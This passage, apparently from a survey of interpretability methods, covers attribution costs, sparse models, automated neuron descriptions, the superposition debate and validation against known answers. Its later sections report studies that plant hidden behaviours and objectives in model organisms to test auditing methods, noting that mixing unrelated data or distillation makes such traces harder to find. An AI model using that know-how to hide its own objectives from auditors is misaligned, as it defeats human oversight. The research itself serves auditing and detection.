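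*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) analyses the written reasoning trace without building a graph of the model's internals. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the trace into units such as sentences and estimates how the log-probability of each unit depends on the units before it. For a 100-sentence trace, leaving out each sentence in turn takes about 100 runs and gives information on 4,950 pairs of sentences. On five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. However, the method assumes that the effects of different sentences add up, so it may miss a result that the trace states twice, because leaving out either statement changes little. It also shows only how the written steps depend on one another.

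### Training a model that is easier to analyse

Another option is to spend more on training so that there is less to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) note that one earlier method produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. They trained small models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections.

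For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed all activations outside it at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close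 a nested list wrongly. Predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than explaining an answer already known. Very long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Interpreting them is still laborious, and Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. That is longer than it takes to read an attribution graph, but the result covers a whole task rather than one prompt.

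*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Nobody has yet scaled the approach beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

A sparse model also does not explain a model that is already in use. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate activations between them. When they changed how the sparse model represented a quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect, and both experiments used a model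 with only four layers.

### Costs and failures compared

The figures for Shapley values assume 20 inputs. Those for patching assume a 50-token prompt and a model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

| Method | Number of runs | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | Outputs only | Creates unrealistic combinations of inputs |
| Sampled Shapley values | About 19,000 for 1,000 orderings | Outputs only | The same, plus random error |
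| TreeSHAP | No separate runs; one calculation over the trees | The trees themselves | Divides credit misleadingly between related inputs |
| Leaving out reasoning steps | About one per step | Token probabilities for a supplied text | Misses steps that repeat one another |
| Activation patching | 7,200, plus one on each original prompt | Weights and activations | Misses components that back each other up |
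| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Weights and activations | Misses components whose gradient is near zero |
| ACDC | About one per edge; 32,000 for GPT-2 Small | Weights and activations | Circuit depends on the threshold and order of testing |
| Attribution graph | About one backward pass per active feature, then one to two hours of reading | Weights, activations and a trained transcoder | Omits why the model attended where it did |
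| Weight-sparse model | Many pruning steps per task, after 100 to 1,000 times the usual training compute | Training data and the means to train a new model | Explains the new model, not the one in use |

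## Describing neurons and features in words at scale

After tracing a circuit, an analyst still has to describe its components, and a large model has too many for people to describe by hand. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 13 working years to describe them. Language models can now do this cheaply. Most researchers had concluded that individual neurons were poor candidates for description, but in October 2026 one of the people behind that conclusion withdrew it.

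### Writing a description and scoring it

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large corpus and keep the excerpts on which the neuron or dictionary entry is most active, with its activation on each token.
2. Show some of these excerpts to a language model and ask it to describe what the active tokens have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new excerpts, ask it to predict the activations, and compare its predictions with the real ones.

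Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Their score is based on the correlation between predicted and real activations, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and near 0 for useless ones. Willison notes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that the team also grouped similar descriptions and had GPT-4 label each group.

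The scoring step is necessary because two language models may describe the same feature differently. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists two descriptions of one dictionary entry for the smallest GPT-2 model. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "words related to cleaning or clearing", and GPT-4o mini as instances of the word "clean" or its variations. Both descriptions predict that the entry will be active on excerpts containing "clean", but only the first predicts activity on "she cleared the table", so that excerpt can distinguish between them.

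Predicting an activation for every token is slow. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI later proposed less expensive tests, including detection, in which the language model predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. A description can pass this test even if it is wrong about which words activate the feature.

### The price of labelling a whole model

For $N$ neurons, the cost is

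$$N\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}),$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens that the language model reads and writes for each neuron, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. The table applies this to GPT-2 XL. It assumes a small commercial model that costs $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, excerpts of 100 tokens, and 500 tokens of instructions.

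| Task | Tokens read per neuron | Tokens written per neuron | Cost for 307,200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the neuron from 20 excerpts | 2,500 | 50 | $223 |
| Score by detection on 20 excerpts | 2,500 | 40 | $217 |
| Score by predicting every token in 10 excerpts | 1,500 | 3,000 | $1,958 |

In actual use, Patel and colleagues' program for annotating attribution graphs cost roughly a tenth of a cent per feature. At that rate, describing the neurons in GPT-2 XL would cost about $315. Collecting the excerpts adds little, because a single run over a billion tokens produces activations for every neuron and takes about two GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier.

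At the assumed prices, describing 100 million neurons would cost about $73,000, so any company that can train a model that large can afford a first pass. Better descriptions cost more. An AI agent that designs experiments for each neuron might use $1 of computing per neuron, or $307,200 for GPT-2 XL.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A cheap description is of little use if the neuron has no describable role. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, published in 2020 by a team led by Chris Olah, is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model. It responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

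The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a mixture of neurons. Unrelated concepts can then share neurons if they rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the concepts' directions are 72° apart, a concept with strength 1 registers 1 in its own direction, 0.31 in each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 in each of the other two. A later layer with a threshold of 0.5 would identify the concept correctly.

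The arrangement fails when certain pairs of concepts occur together. Suppose "dog" is at 0°, "apple" at 72° and "heart" at 144°. If "dog" and "heart" are both active, each registers only 0.19 in its own direction, because the other partly cancels it. "Apple" registers 0.62, so the later layer would wrongly detect an apple.

If networks represent concepts in superposition, unrelated concepts share a neuron by accident, and studying that neuron will not reveal much. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders for this reason. Olah later wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that he would once have called superposition the field's most important open problem.

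Early measurements seemed to confirm that neurons were the wrong unit to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons and dictionary features in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

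### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 article and started the OpenAI project, now works at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026 as a working hypothesis, he argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition.

He now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

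"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it accounts for more of the images that activate the neuron and for some that do not. But a common theme is weak evidence by itself, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with random directions. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Hyperdimensional's sympathetic response to the essay, unintentionally illustrates the problem. It gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, with the common theme of things manufactured in Italy. An ingenious reader can find a theme in almost any list, so a proposed theme needs to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron.

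Cammarata also withdrew the vision example that had introduced superposition. He and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example.

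A further argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. Under superposition, neurons in smaller networks would be expected to mix unrelated concepts more, because there is less space.

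Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated uses. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a leading language model that responded to "pr", to web addresses in an encoded format and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

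### Why 1.7% and 70% are different measurements

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports. The 95% margin of sampling error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04,$$

or about 4 percentage points. Luck in choosing the 500 neurons therefore cannot explain the difference from 1.7%. The margin does not cover errors of judgement, such as a tendency to see one meaning where another reader would see two.

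The criteria also changed. The 1.7% figure counted neurons whose descriptions scored above 0.7 on a test that included their most active excerpts. When Bills and colleagues used only random text, the share fell to 0.2%. A neuron can fail this test and still have one main meaning. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, and all 10 are about boats. Suppose also that the language model, given the description "boats", predicts equal activity on those 10 tokens and on 30 others about boats. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is then about 0.49, below the 0.7 threshold. A person who read the 10 active tokens could reasonably conclude that the neuron's main meaning was boats.

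Mowshowitz makes the same objection to comparing 1.7% with the essay's figure for a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Goodfire's preliminary audit of that model estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. A neuron in Qwen3 calculates two numbers from its input, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after applying a smooth gate to the first:

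$$h = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}\,u.$$

When $g$ is strongly negative, the gate is almost closed and $h$ is near zero. When $g$ is positive, $h$ takes the sign of $u$, so the neuron can be strongly active in either direction. If one neuron responded to Greek islands at its positive end and to tax law at its negative end, the audit would count two poles with one function each. GPT-2's neurons can fall only slightly below zero, so they effectively have one pole. This difference makes even the 70% and 90% figures hard to compare.

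The results also depend on how much weak activity the analyst includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on this choice and on what counts as one thing, and he calls any single score a rough guide. In the small sets he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he looked only at strong activations.

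### Objections to the essay

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, considered the work merely fine. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the two companies had recently discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

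Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thought the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose and several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

Cammarata replies that why things share a neuron matters more than how many do. If a neuron's two or three meanings are related in the network's computation, an analyst can simply list them. That is a fair defence of studying neurons, but part of Nanda's point still holds. A neuron with three related meanings is readable without having a single meaning, and the headline percentages do not clearly distinguish readable neurons from those with a single meaning.

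Nanda also doubts that partly understanding what each neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. In Hindustan Times' illustration, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Describing each neuron separately would not reveal the plan. The unexplained 2–4% of poles is also a large number in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so roughly 66,000 to 131,000 poles would remain unexplained.

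Cammarata replies that explanations constrain one another, as in a crossword, so the rest should become easier to understand as more explanations are found. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating one concept in it, such as deception. He also hopes that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that highly speculative.

### Testing descriptions by prediction

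On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only some of its neurons. The researchers grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computations the neuron took part in, rather than by how similar the text was. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, mainly concerned Colorado but had a rare second use related to tornadoes. The researchers also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

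To find out whether weak activations matter, they set the weakest 92.2% of these activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which supports focusing on strong activations. But a small average increase can include serious failures on a few tokens. If the original loss were 2 nats, the average increase would be 0.058 nats. If all of that increase fell equally on 1% of tokens, the loss on each would rise by 5.8 nats, making the correct next token about 330 times less likely.

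AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second language model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a much better test than asking whether a theme sounds plausible, but random text is an easy comparison. If only one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron, and the language model is right 95% of the time whether or not a passage activates it, fewer than 2% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron. Passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test.

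A language model could also use the agents' descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real neuron with this simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from disabling the neuron. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results show that the descriptions capture a good deal about strong activity, but they do not measure how well a description accounts for everything the neuron does.

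*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of the case. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the same contribution on inputs that look unrelated, promoting the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel.

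An existing automated description of that neuron did not mention "John", because it covered only the text that activated the neuron. Someone labelling neurons should therefore give the language model the words each neuron promotes as well as the excerpts that activate it most. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, since the same neuron may contribute different concepts on different occasions.

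In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. An analyst who has the weights but no labelled data or suitable dictionary can therefore start with neurons at little cost.

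### How much of the obstacle was tools and effort

Cammarata gives five possible reasons why a neuron looks polysemantic: poor tools, poor explanations based on them, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition. Better tools and more work can remove the first two. Poor learning is specific to a particular network, and its developer might have avoided it. Only superposition would make the concepts in a neuron arbitrary.

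Cammarata changed the architecture of the retrained InceptionV1, so it is evidence about poor learning and does not show that better tools would have made the original's last layer readable. GPT-2 XL is a better test of tools and effort, since its weights have not changed since 2019. The gap between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools, more effort or a looser criterion, but nobody knows how much each contributed. Scoring new descriptions of the same 500 neurons with the 2023 test would help to separate these causes and would cost very little.

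Interpreting neuron 4e:55 took a new idea as well as hours of work. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V shape in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. He already had the weights and the images, and the computing required was trivial, but he had not thought to look for one shape instead of two kinds of object.

Researchers had treated the unreadability of neurons as a property of neural networks, but for many neurons it now looks like a practical barrier. The case does not disprove superposition in general, because a network may still represent some concepts only as mixtures of neurons, even if most of its neurons can be read one at a time.

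## Checking an interpretation against known answers

Researchers accepted "cats and cars" as a description of neuron 4e:55 for six years, partly because nobody had a correct description to compare it with. Almost no part of any trained model has a known correct description, so an analyst with the weights, the training data and a large budget can produce an explanation and still not know whether it is right.

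The analyst can test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do on new inputs, or by changing the model's activations and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The analyst can also test the method that produced the explanation by running it on an untrained network or on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known property.

### Prediction and intervention

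A false explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly. Someone who believed that the modular addition network adds and carries could predict every answer correctly, although the network works with angles. Testing the outputs cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same answers.

An analyst can test an interpretation by intervening on the network. If the network represents a number as an angle, changing that angle should change the answer by a predictable amount. But altering almost any activation may disrupt the network's output, so the analyst has to compare the result with the effect of a similar change that should not matter.

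Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. Fine-tuning had shifted the models' activations in much the same direction even on unrelated text. They suspected overfitting, because all of a model's training examples shared a topic and the model could reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time.

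To test this, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced only the part of each activation that lay along the suspect direction $\mathbf{d}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = P\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^\top}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and $\mathbf{d}$ is (1, 1). If the original activations are (1, 1) and the fine-tuned ones are (5, 1), the result is (3, −1). The sum of the two activations returns to its original value of 2, while the difference between them stays at 4.

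If the shift is overfitting, this replacement should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning text and better on ordinary text. Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In a Gemma model, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning text, but the effect on ordinary text was no clearer than in the comparison runs.

For those runs, Minder and colleagues used the difference between the model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens as the comparison, since the model is likely to use such directions. Later layers may ignore most random directions, so comparing against those would make any real direction look important. Replacing activations along the token-difference directions generally had little effect, although it did more damage in Gemma. Even with a good comparison, a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation of the network.

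### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can distinguish a trained network from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model. Three versions differed in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model.

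| Version | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised | Replaced each set of weights with noise of the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except for embeddings | The same, but kept the trained weights that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Untrained | Used Pythia's actual starting weights |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared |

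A language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries from each dictionary. In the main test of these descriptions, called fuzzing, a language model judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones where the entry is active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest Pythia model, the description scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models. In many settings, two measures of reconstruction, explained variance and cosine similarity, did not clearly separate the trained and randomised versions. Another common measure, the loss recovered when a model runs on the dictionary's reconstruction, is meaningless for a random network because the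 network's predictions are very poor with or without the dictionary.

A random network can produce describable entries because it processes each token consistently. Every occurrence of "clean" starts with the same embedding and passes through the same weights, so a dictionary can have an entry for it. The description "the word 'clean'" then predicts the entry well, even though the network has learned nothing about cleaning. The noise control removes this consistency, which would explain its low score.

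Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of an entry's total activation that falls on token $i$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when an entry responds to a single token and about 2.08 when it responds equally to eight. In trained models, it increased in later layers, as one would expect if the entries were becoming more abstract, while in the randomised versions it tended to stay low. Entropy therefore differed between trained and randomised models in a way that the description scores did not. However, the noise control also had high entropy. An entry with high entropy may represent an abstract concept or nothing at all, so the analyst needs to check its description score too.

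Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores do not show that a dictionary has found features the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and they cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Their own experiments covered only Pythia models.

The choice of random network also affects the comparison. The randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia's starting weights did, possibly because their weights were on the same scale as the trained ones. An analyst who compares a model only with its untrained starting point may mistake a difference of scale for learning, so it is worth comparing the model with a randomised version too.

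Another check uses artificial data built from known features. Heap and colleagues confirmed that an SAE can recover such features almost perfectly if it has enough entries and a suitable sparsity penalty. This usefully tests the software, but the data was designed to have the structure that SAEs are built to find, and a real model's activations may lack it.

### The traces left by narrow fine-tuning

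Researchers plant a known behaviour in a model organism, such as the one the four auditing teams investigated, to test whether a method can find it. But a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find.

Minder and colleagues tested this with 33 model organisms based on seven models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad advice that also made them misbehave more generally, six played a game in which they kept a word secret, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

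The method needs the original model as well as the fine-tuned one, but not the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
2. Average the difference between the two models at each position.
3. Translate the average difference into tokens, by inserting it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and recording what the model is likely to write.
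4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. This is called steering.

One model had been trained on risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

An AI agent then used these results to guess what each model had been trained to do. It identified the broad objective in 91% of cases with five additional queries to the models. An agent that saw only ordinary outputs did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 queries. The traces of the narrow training remained readable even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, a comparison that also includes all the changes made by chat training.

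Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One unrelated example for every ten narrow ones weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. The extra text sometimes weakened the planted belief too, especially in the Llama model, so the traces may have weakened partly because the belief did.

Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. The 91% success rate therefore applies to models with an obvious trace that ordinary training may not leave. Minder and colleagues recommend including as much unrelated data as possible when training model organisms, as long as the model still learns the intended behaviour.

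### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much a method's success depends on the way the behaviour was planted. They taught small models to repeat eight false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever the subject was military. The models were based on the fully open OLMo2-1B and Google's gemma-3-1b-it.

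The researchers used three kinds of training data: example conversations, documents that described or implied the behaviour, and pairs of answers in which only one showed it. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. They used each kind of data with and without an equal amount of unrelated text, giving six methods of fine-tuning a finished model.

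For the seventh method, integrated training, the researchers started from an earlier stage of OLMo's development and repeated the developer's DPO training with less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs changed or added. The resulting model approximates what the developer would have produced if its original data had happened to favour the behaviour.

One model for each combination of three behaviours, two base models and seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 repeated the cake experiment with the data in a different order, and five tested a different source of data for the submarine behaviour, making 61 in all.

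A behaviour that appears more often is easier to notice, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until each behaviour appeared at a similar rate whichever method they used. In the main OLMo models, training raised the rate of the false cake facts from 3% to 23–31% of relevant answers, the preference for Italian food from 3% to 9–15%, and submarines from 21% to 75–81%. They left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because an investigator could too easily guess the behaviour from the OLMo versions' ordinary answers.

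They then tried four interpretation methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering worked much as in the earlier study. The logit lens converts activations directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The Jacobian lens adds a correction for how representations change between layers. In the main tests, all four methods used the difference between the trained model and the one it came from.

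The table shows logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. Each score is the probability assigned to relevant tokens among the top 100, averaged over positions in the text.

| Training method | Answers mentioning submarines | Score at the second-last layer | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
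| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the highest score was about 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentioned submarines slightly more often. At the second-last layer, the two models' order was reversed. An analyst who tried only one model and one layer could therefore conclude that the logit lens worked very well or hardly at all.

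An earlier version of the paper, with 54 models, compared the easiest and hardest models for each behaviour and interpretation method. The easiest scored 1.2 to 20.4 times as high as the hardest, excluding scores indistinguishable from noise. The ranking of the training methods often changed with the behaviour and sometimes with the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the cake behaviour, which was hard to detect anyway.

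Integrated training often produced models that were harder to interpret. With activation oracles, these models were among the hardest for all three behaviours, although Italian food was an exception with the logit lens. Adding unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In the earlier version's six comparisons using activation oracles, the added data made the behaviour harder to detect in four and easier in two.

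Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. The teachers were the trained models and others that had only been instructed to show the behaviour. Each student was built on a different base model from its teacher's. The students showed the behaviour at roughly the intended rates but, with some exceptions, were generally much harder to interpret than models trained directly. The researchers tested all the students with activation oracles, but only some with the other three methods.

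The students learned from all of a teacher's answers on the relevant subject, including those that did not show the behaviour, so a teacher that favours Italian food in one answer in eight would provide mostly ordinary answers. This mix may make the student's training less narrow and the traces it leaves fainter, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

### Noise and the need for an original model

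Szablewski and colleagues measured how often their judges reported a behaviour that wasn't there by having each judge score models trained to do something else. For example, the submarine judge scored models trained to favour Italian food, so any score it gave was noise.

This check undermined the results from SAEs, which the researchers had also tried on 12 of the Gemma models. On unrelated prompts, only one model scored above the noise threshold, with 0.062 against a threshold of 0.057. About 5% of noise scores should exceed that threshold, so 0.6 of the 12 models would be expected to pass by chance. SAEs did better when the prompts concerned military subjects, but an analyst would first have to know which subject to try.

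Access to the original model mattered even more for the logit lens. The submarine model scored 0.687 when the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from its own before applying the lens, and 0.000012 when they did not. An analyst studying an unwanted behaviour in a commercial model may have no copy from before the behaviour developed. In that case, a benchmark that supplies such a copy tests an easier problem than the one the analyst faces.

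### From planted behaviours to ordinary ones

*Lottery* tested three harmless behaviours in models with about 1 billion parameters, so the differences it found may not be the same size in larger models or for behaviours such as deception. Models matched on how often a behaviour appears may also still differ in other ways. Integrated training is more realistic than fine-tuning a finished model, but it changes only one stage of training. Someone still planted the behaviour, so the study does not measure how easily these methods would find one that nobody intended.

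An analyst cannot take a method's success rate on one set of planted behaviours and apply it to behaviours that arose in ordinary training. The agent used by Minder and colleagues succeeded on 30 of 33 models, and a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 76% to 97%. This interval describes the uncertainty only for similar models made in similar ways. Testing another thousand such models would narrow it but would not show how well the method works on ordinary chat training.

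Using the wrong success rate matters most when a method finds nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 91% of such objectives, a negative result reduces the probability to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.09}{0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5} \approx 8\%.$$

If it detects only 20% of objectives that arise in ordinary training, the probability after the same result is 44%. The analyst might approve the model in the first case and keep investigating in the second, but cannot tell from a benchmark of narrowly fine-tuned models which case applies.

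A better benchmark would plant each behaviour in several ways, including integrated training and distillation, and report results for each separately. It would also match how often the behaviour appears across the models, measure the noise and include tests without the original model. A method that failed on most of these models would be a poor choice for an audit. One that succeeded on all of them would deserve more confidence, but its success rate on unplanned behaviours would still be unknown.

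## Telling a practical barrier from a limit in principle

When an interpretation leaves a gap, an analyst needs to know whether more resources would close it. One way to find out is to imagine having all the relevant data, then complete access to the model and its records, then a budget a thousand times larger, and to ask after each step whether the obstacle remains. If it disappears, it was practical, and the resource added at that step is what was missing.

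The second step removes the secrecy of the sentencing tool COMPAS. At the third, the labour of reading a million-entry dictionary is no longer a barrier, because a thousand readers could finish the eight working years of reading in about two days.

Many obstacles can be only partly removed. In the example of the false claim about a drug, the three steps together would let the analyst retrain the model a thousand times, leaving out a different group of suspect pages each time. But the 400 pages that mention the drug form about $10^{120}$ possible groups, so most would remain untested.

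A thousand is an arbitrary figure, but it separates methods whose computation grows steadily from those whose computation grows exponentially. If a method's computation is proportional to the size of the model, a thousand times more computation covers a model a thousand times larger. If the computation doubles with each extra input, as it does when a program calculates Shapley values by trying every subset of inputs, the same increase covers only about ten more inputs.

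An obstacle that remains after all three steps may still not be a limit in principle. For example, researchers needed a new idea to interpret neuron 4e:55, not more data, access or computing power. Establishing a limit in principle requires a proof, which applies only to the question it addresses and under its assumptions.

### Opacity and the abilities of the knower

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) draws a related distinction between epistemic opacity and essential epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing or justifying the result. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

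Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, but his definition also fits a language model. Llama 3.1 8B performs about 16 billion operations per token, which would take a person roughly 500 years at one per second. A thousand people could share the work and finish in six months, but none of them would follow the whole calculation. This kind of opacity remains after all three steps of the test.

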